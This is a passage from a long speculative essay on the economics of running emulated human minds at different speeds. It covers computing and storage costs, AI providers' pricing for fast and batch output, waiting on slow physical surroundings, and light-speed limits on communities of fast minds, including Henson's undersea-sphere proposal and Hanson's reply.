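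| Computing needed at human speed | Cost of one subjective hour | Slowest sensible speed, with storage at 5 cents an hour | Subjective time per clock year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 calculations per second | $2 | 1/40 | 9 days |
| 10^18 calculations per second | $2,000 | 1/40,000 | 13 minutes |
| As much as the Digital Brain used | $3.4 million | about 1/70 million | half a second |

All three speeds are higher than Hanson's middle estimate, and the first two are above his whole range. With OpenAI's storage price, all three would be more than 8,000 times higher. With storage at 5 cents an hour, the speed would fall to 10^-10 only if a subjective hour cost $500 million, enough to rent 250 million H100s for an hour. A very detailed model of each cell might need that much computing, but it would probably need more memory too. At recent prices, the slowest sensible speed therefore looks higher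 than Hanson thought. Better software would raise it further by lowering the cost of computing relative to storage.

Hard disks are much too slow for a processor to use as its working memory. A cheap retired em would probably sit on disk nearly all the time. Now and then a computer would load it, run it at an ordinary speed and store it again. Its average speed over the year could be 1/40,000 even if it never ran slowly while awake.

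The revised figures greatly change which speed is cheapest, but barely change how much running at that speed saves. If the premium stays at the level assumed earlier, the cheapest speed is about 1,600 with a memory charge of 1/40 of the computing cost, and 0.1 with Hanson's middle estimate. In both cases, memory and the premium together add less than 0.01% to the cost of a subjective hour at the cheapest speed.

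### What AI companies charge for speed

AI companies already sell output from the same language model at different speeds. They charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A model thinks by producing tokens, so with no market for ems, the price of a token is the closest thing to the price of a subjective second. The table gives prices per million output tokens in autumn 2026, from OpenAI's page and Anthropic's *Pricing*.

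| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $50 | $100 |

Anthropic's fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the price per token. The company's *Fast mode* documentation states that the model is the same, with no change in its intelligence or abilities. A customer who runs fast mode all day gets up to 2.5 times as many tokens but pays a daily bill up to five times as high, so cost rises faster than speed.

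The premium used to be larger. When Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026, output cost $150 per million tokens instead of $25, as Willison noted in *Claude* (2026). Customers paid six times as much per token for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic recommended fast mode for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard speed for long unattended jobs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

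Fast output costs more mainly because fewer customers share each run of the hardware. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, explains this in an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. One read can produce a token for each of many customers, perhaps 2,000 or more at a time. With fewer customers, the chips finish sooner, but each customer pays for a larger share of the read.

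Suppose that reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds and each customer in the batch adds 0.01 milliseconds of work.

| Customers in the batch | Tokens per second for each customer | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 1.01 ms |
| 100 | 91 | 0.11 ms |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.02 ms |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.011 ms |

Going from 50 tokens a second to 91 makes each token 5.5 times as expensive. No batch size can provide more than 100 tokens a second on this hardware, because reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds even for one customer. Dropping from 50 tokens a second to 9 saves only 45%, because each customer's own share of the work still takes 0.01 milliseconds per token. Pope therefore expects a special slow mode to save little. The half-price batch service fits this pattern, although the discount probably also reflects that the company can run those jobs when its machines would otherwise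 be idle.

A provider can raise a model's maximum speed by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point. In a simplified version of Erdil's analysis, the time to read the parameters is inversely proportional to the number of chips, while the time the chips spend passing messages grows with the square root of that number. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, runs fastest on about 26 H100s, producing at most 234 tokens a second. Adding more chips slows the model, as it slowed Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation of cortex.

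At this fastest point, the chips spend about twice as long on messages as on reading, so a token costs about three times the minimum. Erdil warns that the cost varies much more in real systems, because larger batches mean larger messages, and a provider that wants speed has to shrink the batch. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Inference Economics of Language Models*, if messages took no time, providers could quadruple the speed each time they doubled the cost per token. At that rate, 2.5 times the speed would cost about 1.6 times as much per token, not far below the doubled price that Anthropic charges.

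Better methods can also make speed cheaper. With speculative decoding, a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI found that this can double a model's speed at no extra cost. Such methods may help explain why the premium for fast mode fell from six times the standard price to twice, though competition could also have lowered it by reducing sellers' profits.

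Anthropic's price list also includes something close to the memory charge in Hanson's curve. A customer who expects to continue a long conversation can pay to keep the model's working state ready. Processing a million tokens of input to Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8. Keeping the result for five minutes adds $2, and keeping it for an hour adds $8, as much as processing the text again. A customer who will be away for longer can discard the state and rebuild it later from the saved text. An em's owner couldn't do this, because the em's memories are part of its state and there is no shorter record to rebuild them from.

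These prices support the general shape of Hanson's curve, in which slow thinking has a minimum cost and the cost rises steeply near the maximum speed. But the speeds on offer differ by a factor of about 2.5, and the faster one already carries a large premium. Hanson expects a premium this large only above about a million times human speed.

Part of the difference comes from sharing. Millions of conversations use the same parameters, so a provider saves a lot by making customers wait until it can read the parameters once for a whole group. Two ems copied from different people have different synapses, so a computer would have to read each set separately at any speed, and slowing down wouldn't reduce that cost. Copies made from one em earlier the same day would still have most of their synapses in common and could save money by sharing. For them, speed might carry a premium much like the one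 AI companies charge.

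## When the surroundings cannot be changed as fast as the mind thinks

A subjective hour costs nearly the same over a wide range of speeds, so the choice of speed within that range depends on what a mind could do with the extra time. A mind that has to act on things that respond slowly may spend most of that time waiting.

In the mailing-list message *Re: advantages of uploading* (1997), the programmer Hal Finney warned that computers, communication and experiments would all seem to slow down by a huge factor. He wrote that people who looked forward to centuries of thinking in a single day would also wait subjective centuries for the weather to change. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a mind at 10,000 times human speed watches a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. This slightly exaggerates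 the time, since a cup falling from table height lands in about 0.4 seconds, which would be just over an hour for such a mind.

### The argument for running slowly

These complaints suggest an argument that minds would run well below the limit of their hardware:

1. Extra speed pays only if a mind can act on its thoughts at the faster pace.
2. A program can rewrite a general-purpose computer (one that can do any computation) almost at once, but most surroundings change much more slowly.
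3. An emulation may live among surroundings that change slowly.
4. Beyond some speed, then, it mostly waits, and whoever pays for its hardware could save money by slowing it down.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in this form. The closest published passage is in Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which calls ems "uploads". Hanson expected the first uploads to work mostly with humans and to manage physical processes tuned to human speed, so running them much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware.

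Tedious waiting would limit how fast minds run only if it also cost someone money. Finney thought a very fast life would be unpleasant, but that competition might push people into it anyway. In reply, Hanson (1997) agreed that this could happen and compared it to the spread of farming. By most accounts, farmers ate worse and worked harder than nomadic herders, yet most people today descend from farmers because farming could support far more people.

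A mind can benefit from extra speed even when it cannot act as fast as it thinks. A mathematician has to act on the world only once, when the proof is finished, and Hanson thought that even uploads with crude fingers and eyes could earn a living by doing mathematics or writing novels. Extra speed can also improve a decision without making it earlier. Sandberg gives the example of airbags, whose control units have 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. Faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated, though he thinks better sensors may have helped more.

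How easily something can be rewritten is different from how quickly it responds. A chess program with fixed rules can answer a fast player within microseconds, although the player can't change it. A workshop can produce almost any object but may take a day to make each one. A fast mind has to wait when its surroundings respond slowly, and this can happen even with a general-purpose computer. If the computer takes ten seconds to load 100 gigabytes of new programs and data, a kilo-em waits nearly three subjective hours.

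The wait a mind experiences is its speed factor multiplied by the response time.

| Response | Clock time | Wait at *s* = 1,000 | Wait at *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory chip returns some data | 100 nanoseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| A web page loads | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Bacteria divide | 20 minutes | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| Wheat ripens | 4 months | 333 years | 333,000 years |

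Whether the argument works therefore depends on where the mind lives and what it has to do there.

### A body small enough to keep up

*Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very small or by being virtual.

Hanson argues in his book that the faster an em runs, the smaller the body it can naturally control. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human mind, would have a body about a millimetre tall. If muscles can move the end of a limb at the same speed in metres per second whatever the limb's length, a limb a thousand times shorter swings through the same angle in a thousandth of the time. The mind has to react a thousand times faster to control it, and gains little by reacting faster still.

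Sandberg's analysis of fast controllers leads to the same rule. Suppose a processor that runs at *f* cycles per second sends a command to a device of size *L*, along which signals travel at speed *v*. The command has to cross the device and a report has to come back, which takes 2*L*/*v* seconds. The wait in processor cycles is therefore

2*Lf*/*v*

Sandberg's paper prints *f* in the denominator, which must be a slip, because a faster processor would then wait for fewer cycles. Most devices also need time to move. He assumes that this time is proportional to size, so it can be written as *KL*, where *K* measures how sluggish the device is. The total wait is

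(2/*v* + *K*)*Lf*

If a mechanical arm one metre long needs 0.1 seconds to respond and signals travel at half the speed of light, a processor running at a billion cycles per second waits about 13 cycles for the signals and 100 million for the arm. Better wiring would make almost no difference. Replacing *f* with the speed factor *s* gives the wait in subjective seconds. A kilo-em would wait 100 seconds for this arm, but only 0.1 seconds for an equally well-made arm a millimetre long. Shrinking a body in proportion to the mind's speed keeps *s* × *L* the same, so the body feels as responsive as before.

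Other things would feel different, because gravity doesn't shrink with the body.

| Speed factor | Matching height | Strength of gravity as it would seem | Subjective time to fall one's own height, ignoring air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 metres | normal | 0.6 seconds |
| 260 | 7 millimetres | 1/260 | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.8 millimetres | 1/1,000 | 19 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 micrometres | 1/1,000,000 | 10 minutes |

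The last body would be about the size of a bacterium. Wind would be a problem long before bodies got that small, because a body's weight shrinks faster than the surface the wind pushes against.

The 7-millimetre body comes from Hanson's 1994 essay. He assumed computers made from molecular-scale moving parts and calculated that a brain running 260 times as fast as a human's would fit inside the body's head and draw about 16 watts. He joked that such people would glow like Tinkerbell, and suggested they live underwater to keep cool. A body that size has about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, so it would have to shed nearly 600,000 watts per square metre, more than 10,000 times the human figure. If it lost heat only by radiation, its surface would reach about 1,500°C, which is hot enough to glow.

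A kilo-em's body would be harder to build than the 7-millimetre one. Its head would have 1/57 of the room, and its brain would have to do almost four times as many calculations per second, so the hardware would need about 220 times as much computing power per unit of volume. The em could instead keep its brain in a larger machine nearby and control the body over a fast link, as Hanson also proposed.

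Living animals suggest that Hanson's matching rule may overstate how much faster smaller bodies can move. The time an animal takes to make a movement shrinks only with about the square root of its limb length. At that rate, a body a thousand times shorter would move only about 32 times faster, so it would suit a mind at *s* = 32. The rule fits motions that muscles or motors drive directly, such as turning the head, better than it fits walking, in which gravity drives much of the motion.

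Sight would also get worse because, as Sandberg points out, faster sensors produce dimmer and noisier images. If light of intensity *I* reaches a sensor that takes *f* readings per second, the energy collected per reading is *I*/*f*. Suppose a camera pixel collects 10,000 photons per frame. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies by about 100, or 1%. At a thousand times the frame rate, the pixel collects ten photons per frame, and the count varies by about three, or 32%. Fast sensors therefore need bright surroundings or sensitivity to a wide range of signals.

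A small eye adds to this problem because it lets in less light. It also blurs the picture, since light spreads when it passes through a narrow opening. A human pupil is about 3 millimetres across, so a kilo-em's would be about 3 micrometres, only a few wavelengths of visible light. The em couldn't distinguish two objects less than about 12 degrees apart, a gap wider than a fist at arm's length. Larger cameras elsewhere could supply a sharper picture, but the em would then no longer be seeing with its own body.

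A small body lets a mind make use of a higher speed, but only for small-scale work. A millimetre-tall em might repair tiny machinery but could not load a lorry. If it controlled a human-sized body, each movement would seem a thousand times slower. For work on that scale, the argument for running near human speed remains strong.

### Machines and experiments

In *RE: outloading again* (2001), Eugene Leitl described how the outdoors would look to people living up to a million times faster than humans. An hour of his afternoon walk would last about a century for them, and the landscape would seem completely still. He thought nanometre-scale machines would be an exception, because their parts could move about 100 billion times a second. He expected people to leave larger construction work to automation, which can't get bored.

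That would spare the fast mind from watching, but the building would not go up any sooner. Once the mind had drawn the plans, its speed would make little difference until the automation ran into a problem.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, explores this limit using a sealed room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes during each day outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. A hedge fund could send its analysts in with a large store of data, and a software company could have its programmers clear a year's backlog overnight, but the software would still need testing and review in the outside world. A medical researcher could bring in papers about rats but could not run trials on patients. Even a review of published papers might stall, because papers often leave out exact numbers and the researcher would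 have to write to their authors outside.

The limit works like Amdahl's law for processors, in which speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Suppose a research project needs 1,000 hours of thought and 100 hours of experiments that nobody can speed up, and no useful thinking happens during the experiments.

| Speed factor | Clock hours to finish | Subjective hours, including waiting |
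|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves 900 hours, while the last, from 100 to 1,000, saves nine. Processing costs grow with the number of subjective hours, so if the mind stays awake throughout, that last increase costs about nine times as much and finishes the project 8% sooner. The extra cost could be worthwhile in a race for a patent, but few other projects would justify it.

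The best speed depends heavily on how a project's work divides between thinking and experiments. If the project needed only six minutes of experiments, the same increase in speed from 100 to 1,000 would cut its length from 10.1 hours to 1.1. A chemist and a logician could therefore have good reasons to run at very different speeds, even on identical hardware.

### A virtual world that runs faster too

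A mind could avoid waiting for the physical world by living in a simulation that runs as fast as it does. Finney doubted this would work well. He argued that to a mind running at a million times human speed, computers would seem a million times slower, so they could produce only crude surroundings, and the inhabitants might have to live in a "cartoon world".

The biologist PZ Myers made a harsher version of the objection in the comments on his blog post *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012). He wrote that a fast simulated brain would be in a sensory deprivation tank unless someone also built a vastly accelerated model of the universe. A commenter, Andrew G., replied that a sane life requires a simulated body and some ordinary scenery, and that neither is as complex as the brain. Classical mechanics would be good enough for the scenery unless the simulated person had a physics laboratory.

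Andrew G. makes the stronger argument in this exchange. A detailed brain model may need 10,000 steps for each subjective second, whereas a smooth moving picture needs about 60 frames. A computer that can keep up with the brain model therefore has the time of more than 160 brain steps to prepare each frame. The work of drawing a frame can also be split easily among many processors, because the parts of a frame depend little on one another.

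The expense should be modest too. A good video game running at human speed needs about one graphics processor. The optimistic estimates of a brain's computing needs ranged from one H100 to a thousand, so the scenery might add anywhere from 0.1% to 100% to the cost of running an em. If the em speeds up, both costs rise in about the same proportion. Finney's cartoon world would be likely only if fast brains ran on special hardware while their surroundings had to run on ordinary computers.

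Simulating company would take more computing than simulating scenery. Hanson expects that virtual worlds could rarely include intelligent characters for their inhabitants to talk to, since a character that thinks like a person may need as much computing as a person. A fast em would need other ems running at a similar speed to talk to, or it would have to wait a long time for replies.

Fixed rules don't slow a mind down. Someone who can't change the laws of a virtual world is like a human who can't change the laws of physics. But a fast mind gets through fixed content quickly. In *Interactions between downloaded and flesh-and-blood humans after the Singularity* (2002), Finney suggested that fast minds could spend their breaks reading online discussions and watching recorded films, which don't have to respond to the viewer. He joked that renting 1,000 videos a week would cost a quarter of a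 million dollars a year.

Slow surroundings are a greater problem for work than for leisure. Hanson observed that a virtual world for relaxing can be anything its users want, but one for useful work has to reflect the physical, social or software systems that the work is about. A virtual factory can show a fast manager the state of a real one, but the real factory's furnace still takes just as long to heat up.

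Simulation could sometimes replace the real process. An architect could test a simulated bridge in minutes instead of waiting years for traffic to wear out a real one. But many processes are harder to simulate than to observe. The 2025 model of a whole mouse cortex ran up to 32 times slower than real time. At that pace, a kilo-em studying the model would wait nearly nine subjective hours for one second of activity, compared with 17 minutes if it studied a live mouse.

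### Hardware built only for emulation

Hanson expects most emulation hardware to be specialised for running brains. An em on such a machine couldn't use its spare processors to run a calculator or a drawing program. It would have to use tools on separate computers, which might not have sped up at the same rate.

At *s* = 1,000, a processor that completes three billion cycles a second would seem to complete three million, about the pace of a home computer in the early 1980s. At *s* = 1,000,000, it would seem to complete 3,000, compared with the 5,000 additions a second that ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, could do.

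In *Em Software Results*, an excerpt from a draft of his book, Hanson argues that this gap would widen. For more than a decade, the cost of computing had fallen much faster than the speed of individual processors had risen. Cheaper processors can speed up an em, because its brain model can run on many of them in parallel, but they speed up serial software much less. Serial programs would therefore seem slower and slower to ems.

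He expects ems to change how they write software as a result. Programmers would avoid tools with a large serial part. They would run jobs such as checking code for certain errors in parallel with other work, or not at all. If parallel software proved too hard to write, they might use less software and give more of the work to other ems.

Hanson makes an exception for software that doesn't have to interact with slow physical systems. With good enough parallel tools, an engineer could write it productively even at the top cheap speed. At a million times human speed, one engineer could spend a subjective century on a single program and finish in about 53 minutes. The engineer would keep local copies of any software libraries needed. Temporary copies of the engineer could look for bugs or try out different designs, then report back. The project might not need a team, because one mind would know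 how all the parts fit together.

The exception depends on very fast tools. Suppose the engineer rebuilds and tests the program once each subjective day, or about 36,500 times in a century. If each build takes a tenth of a second of clock time, the builds add about an hour, and the project takes two hours instead of one. If each build takes a minute, they add 25 days. At *s* = 1,000, the thinking would take about 37 days, for a total of 62. A thousandfold increase in speed, to *s* = 1,000,000, would cut the thinking to about an hour but leave the 25 days of builds, so the project would be only about two and a half times faster.

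BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, is a small existing example of a network that runs much faster than its surroundings. It uses analogue circuits whose voltages imitate those of neurons. The circuits charge and discharge about 1,000 times faster than living cells, which fixes the speed of the network. An experimenter can't slow it to human speed to suit a slow camera or robot. The experimenter also can't pause it, because the voltages keep changing whether or not a signal arrives.

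In 2019, a Heidelberg team trained a prototype chip with 32 neurons to play a simplified version of Pong. The neurons had to move a paddle to meet a ball, and the strength of their connections changed according to how well they did. The team ran the game on a small processor on the same chip. If the game had run on an ordinary computer that took a millisecond to exchange messages with the chip, each reply would have arrived after a second of the network's own time, too late to be much use. The group later ran a model of how bees find their way home, and simulated the bee's journey on the chip as well.

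Pong is a very simple world and 32 neurons are far from a mind, but the experiments show that providing fast surroundings can be easier than slowing the network. They also show that some hardware cannot be slowed down or paused. An em that needed to slow down or pause would have to run on digital chips, or on analogue chips with some way to record every voltage and restore it later.

### What it costs to avoid the wait

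A digital em can also deal with slow surroundings by pausing or slowing down. Hara Ra (1997), in another reply to Finney's message, pointed out that an upload in control of its own speed could suspend itself until a delay was over, and so experience no wait. Gwern notes that an emulation with nothing useful to do can slow down to human speed, which the people in the sealed chamber can't do.

If the mind in the research project is paused during the 100 hours of experiments, it lives only 1,000 subjective hours at any speed, so it needs no more processing at *s* = 1,000 than at *s* = 1. It could run fast whenever it was awake and still have a low average speed. This is the best reply to the argument for running slowly, because the mind would still spend most of its time waiting, but the waiting would need no processing.

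A paused mind uses little energy, but its state still occupies the machine, so somebody has to keep paying for the hardware. Pausing would save very little on today's chips, where hardware rent is most of the cost, and up to half the cost on the reversible computers that Hanson expects. To save the rent as well, the owner would have to move the mind's state into storage and let someone else use the processors. Moving a 100-terabyte state over a link that carries one terabyte a second would take 100 seconds in each direction.

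That delay is negligible before an experiment that lasts a day, but too long for pausing between the movements of a crane. For work with many short waits, it is cheaper to run the mind slowly on fewer processors. The argument therefore still mostly holds for such work, but fails when the waits are long enough to pause the mind.

Pauses can also put a mind out of touch with its friends. A mind that sleeps for one clock hour while its friends run at *s* = 1,000 misses nearly six weeks of their lives. Leitl thought falling out of touch with a fast society would matter for this reason. Finney described a slow holiday among humans as possible but expensive, since the person gives up the income from the fast work they could have done.

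A mind could switch to another project instead of stopping. Suppose each project needs one subjective hour of thought and then a one-hour wait, by the clock, for something outside to respond. A kilo-em finishes its hour of thought in 3.6 seconds, so it would need about 1,000 projects to stay busy. By the time it returned to the first, it would have spent 1,000 subjective hours on the others, or six months of eight-hour working days, so it would need good notes.

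Hara Ra proposed making copies instead, each waiting for a different project. A copy that woke only for its own project would remember it well. On the cost figures used earlier, keeping 1,000 copies in memory would add only about 1% to the cost of one mind thinking constantly at *s* = 1,000, although moving them in and out of the processors would cost extra. But 1,000 copies at human speed would do about as much work for about the same price, so copying keeps the hardware busy but gives little reason to prefer fast minds. Hara Ra also expected the copies to rejoin when their tasks were done, but combining the memories of different brains is far beyond the limited tweaks that Hanson thinks people could make to ems.

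A researcher who stays awake during an experiment can plan the next one. This is useful at human speed, where planning may take longer than the experiment, but it saves a kilo-em very little clock time, because an hour of planning takes it only 3.6 seconds. The work of preparing for every possible result also grows quickly. If each experiment can turn out in ten ways, there are 10 cases to consider for the next experiment, 100 for the one after and 1,000 for the third, so a mind that does a thousand times as much thinking can prepare for about three experiments ahead.

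Extra thinking would help much more if it reduced the number of experiments needed. A mind that had spent a subjective month studying the existing evidence might find one decisive test to replace ten routine ones. How often that happens probably varies a lot between fields, and nobody has measured how many experiments a thousandfold increase in thinking time would eliminate.

The surroundings could also change over time. Hanson suggests that high speed might not be economical at first, but that faster standards would become more economical as uploads made up more of the economy. A factory with only a few fast managers has to keep machines that suit everyone else. One staffed entirely by kilo-ems could use smaller machines that move faster, and so could its suppliers. Minds could then run at higher speeds before waiting took up most of their time.

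Some kinds of work would speed up more than others. Software and small mechanisms could speed up a great deal, while crops and human drug trials would still take months. Transport would also lag. A kilo-em would wait three subjective weeks for a lorry to make a half-hour trip across a city. Hanson therefore expects ems to make most goods close to where they use them, and to lose most of their interest in space travel.

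## Signal delay, and whether minds would race to the top speed

Even a mind that never interacts with the physical world has to wait for messages from other minds, and those messages can't travel faster than light. So the faster two minds run, the closer together they have to be to hold a conversation.

### How far apart two fast minds can be

Suppose two minds run at speed factor *s* and want a reply to arrive within *t* subjective seconds, not counting the time spent thinking of it. The message and the reply then have *t*/*s* clock seconds between them. In that time light, which travels at *c* (about 300,000 kilometres per second), covers a distance of *ct*/*s*. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest distance between the minds is

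*D* = *ct* ÷ 2*s*

Hanson expects ems to meet comfortably in virtual reality when the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. If their reaction time is 0.1 subjective seconds, two kilo-ems can be up to 15 kilometres apart. Henson used a looser standard, a telephone conversation with a delay of up to two subjective seconds. By that standard, minds running a million times faster than humans have to be within 300 metres of each other.

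| Speed factor | Greatest distance for a 0.1-second delay | Greatest distance for a two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 300 km |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 300 m |
| 100,000,000 | 15 cm | 3 m |

Two seconds is a generous limit, since people already find the delay of about half a second on calls through high-orbit satellites awkward. With a half-second limit, Henson's minds would have to be within 75 metres of each other.

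Sandberg gives the speed of signals in optical fibre as about 70% of the speed of light in empty space, which cuts the kilo-em's 15 kilometres to about 10. Network equipment adds more delay. At LineShine's 1.07 microseconds per hop, a message and its reply take at least 2.1 microseconds. A kilo-em wouldn't notice this, but for a mind at *s* = 1,000,000 it is 2.1 subjective seconds, more than Henson's whole allowance. Quantum entanglement can't get around the delay, although some of his readers hoped it would, because measuring one entangled particle sends no message to whoever holds the other.

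*subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that connections would also seem to carry less data. At a million times human speed, a link that carries a gigabyte per second delivers only a kilobyte per subjective second. More cables would solve this but would not make messages arrive sooner.

Delay gives a mind some reason to run more slowly if it has to meet many people. In a flat city, the number of people within reach grows with the square of the distance. If a city has a radius of 15 kilometres and an evenly spread population, a kilo-em at its centre can meet everyone without moving its brain to other hardware. At twice the speed, it can reach only half as far, and so can meet only a quarter of them. A small team that mostly talks among itself loses much less, since ten computers the size of coffee cups would fit on a shelf.

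### Henson's undersea spheres

Henson's essay, *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, combines the distance limit with a claim about what people want. He argues that intelligence is attractive, and that people seem intelligent partly by thinking faster than the person they hope to impress. Once people could buy faster thinking, everyone would have to keep speeding up to keep up with everyone else, and they would soon reach the hardware's limit, which he took to be about a million times human speed, and possibly 100 million.

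These people would live in simulations and would have to live close together. Henson had long doubted that a very large computer could be a single mind, because its distant parts would not know what was happening elsewhere. He thought cultures had a similar problem, and his examples were Magellan's expedition around the world, which was out of touch for three years, and the Roman Empire, which he believed broke up partly because its communications failed.

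He therefore expected people to gather in spheres 300 metres wide, deep in the ocean, where the water would keep them cool. He assumed each person's computer would be the size of a coffee cup, an estimate by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and treated it as a cube 10 centimetres wide. The sphere has a surface of about 283,000 square metres, so a single layer of cubes, 100 to the square metre, would hold about 28 million people.

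Each person would use 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a biological brain. Henson assumed that more efficient hardware would supply the other factor of a thousand in speed. The total is 560 gigawatts (he printed 540), or roughly a sixth of the world's present electricity output. A litre of seawater per second would carry away each person's heat, warming by about 5°C. The whole sphere would need 28,000 cubic metres per second, more than the average flow of the Mississippi.

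A resident who wanted to talk to someone across the sphere without the delay could move to spare hardware near that person, and Henson suggested keeping about a tenth of the brains empty for this. But the LessWrong essay estimates that sending a 100-terabyte mind would take about ten seconds, even over all the fibre that crossed the Atlantic around 2011. The traveller could pause during the transfer, but friends running at *s* = 1,000,000 would experience a wait of nearly four months.

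Running ten times faster would cut a sphere's diameter to a tenth and its surface, and therefore its population, to a hundredth. By Henson's figures, a community at *s* = 100,000 could have 2.8 billion members, one at 10 million could have 280,000, and one at 100 million only 2,800. He called this a "physics-enforced oligarchy" and asked whether readers would want to leave a slow "slum" for one of the elite spheres.

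The hundredfold rule holds only if the computers are in a single layer. If Hanson's branching pipes could cool the inside of the sphere and took up half its volume, the other half would hold about 7 billion people. The population would then fall a thousandfold for each tenfold speedup. But 7 billion people at 20 kilowatts each would use about seven times as much energy as humanity now gets from all sources, so power and cooling would probably limit the population before signal delay did.

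Henson concluded that nobody would surround a star with computers, because a civilisation whose members could keep in touch would have to be much smaller than the Earth. When he reposted the essay in 2024, he added that things might go differently, given observations of Tabby's Star, whose irregular dimming some people have attributed to artificial structures.

Several of the delays in the essay are wrong. The table compares them with the correct figures for a message and its reply at *s* = 1,000,000.

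| Where the other person is | Clock time | Subjective time, as Henson printed it | Correct subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2 months | 30 days |
| Far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 2,169 years | 63 years |
| A spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20 million years | 20 million years |

The third correction matters most, because Henson thought 2,000 years was too long for the members of one state to wait for an answer. Sixty-three years is still a long wait, but Hanson expects ems to remain useful workers for up to a few subjective centuries. One em could therefore send several questions across the Earth's orbit and get answers during its career.

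### Hanson's reply

In the blog post *Henson On Ems*, Hanson accepted most of the calculation but rejected its two assumptions. He argued that because ems reproduce by copying, the ones that spread would be those that put little energy into sex. Some interest in sex would survive, since it is deeply rooted in human minds, but not enough to decide how fast everyone runs. He also argued that running a million times faster should cost about a million times more. He compared this to spending money like a billionaire, which may well be attractive but which most people can't afford.

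The argument from cost works well against running fast to impress others. At $2 per subjective hour, the lowest of the earlier estimates, a mind at *s* = 1,000,000 costs $2 million per clock hour. If it runs that fast to impress someone at human speed, each clock second it spends thinking of a reply costs about $560. Two minds that both ran a million times faster would pay the ordinary price for each subjective hour they spent together, but neither would seem quick to the other.

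The argument is weaker when a mind is working, because it could still cover the cost of running fast if its wage per subjective hour stayed the same. Hanson's objection removes Henson's motive for a race, but ems with no interest in sex might still want to run faster than one another to win an argument or a contract.

Hanson also rejected the idea that a culture can extend only as far as people can talk without delay. People had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures exist today although almost anyone can telephone anyone else. City size has depended more on how far people can travel in an hour. He allowed that ems might have some unit of organisation spanning the distance over which they could talk easily, but he expected important dealings over longer distances too.

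The corrected delays support Hanson's case. At *s* = 1,000,000, an em on the far side of the Earth could reply within 1.5 subjective days, much sooner than a letter could cross an ocean by sail. At 10 million the wait would be about 15 days, and it would exceed the three years of Magellan's voyage only at speeds near a billion. If a culture can survive weeks of delay, ems anywhere on Earth could share one at about 1.3 million, the top speed in Hanson's hardware estimate.

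The LessWrong essay is more pessimistic. It divides the time a message takes to arrive by the time a neuron takes to fire, about one millisecond. When messengers needed months to cross a continent, this ratio was more than a billion, and new ideas and habits of speech appeared in each place faster than they could spread, so languages and cultures split. Today the ratio is a few hundred. For minds running a million times faster, it would return to about 100 million, which the essay likens to conditions in the Roman Empire or the United States before the Civil War. But Rome ruled from Britain to Egypt for centuries, so this comparison supports Hanson's argument at least as well.

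Delay may do more damage to governments than to cultures. Sandberg notes that an empire can't hold a province if rebels can dig in before troops arrive from the capital, unless local governors have the power to respond. At *s* = 1,000,000, an order from the other side of the Earth arrives within 19 subjective hours, but a missile that takes 30 minutes to fly from Moscow to Washington arrives after 57 subjective years. Rebels who needed to build physical fortifications would also have to wait, but those who only had to take over some computers could finish long before any physical force arrived.

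A limit on the size of each community does not limit the number of communities. Tim Freeman, replying to Henson's essay, pointed out that small groups could keep founding new ones until they filled the universe, although he expected the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". On the mailing list where Henson reposted the essay, Jason Resch suggested keeping copies of the same people in every cluster. An em could then talk to a nearby copy of a distant friend, but the copies would gradually become different people.

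### When the fastest takes most of the gain

Economic competition could start a race for speed as easily as sexual competition could. Sandberg describes the ordinary case, in which each competitor speeds up until going faster would cost more than it earned, and everyone settles at an efficient speed. But if most of the gain goes to whoever is fastest, going beyond that speed can be rational, at least for a while, because slower competitors may be driven out. Competitors may also overshoot by buying the speed they expect to need later.

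A model from Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, shows how much a race can waste. Several rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each can buy units of speed at a cost of *C* per unit. A rival's chance of winning is its share of all the speed that anyone has bought. If it buys *k* units and the others buy *K* between them, its expected profit is

*Vk*/(*k* + *K*) − *Ck*

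Another unit is worth buying as long as it adds more to the expected winnings than *C*. With *N* identical rivals, this stops being true when each has bought

*k* = (*N* − 1)*V* ÷ *N*²*C*

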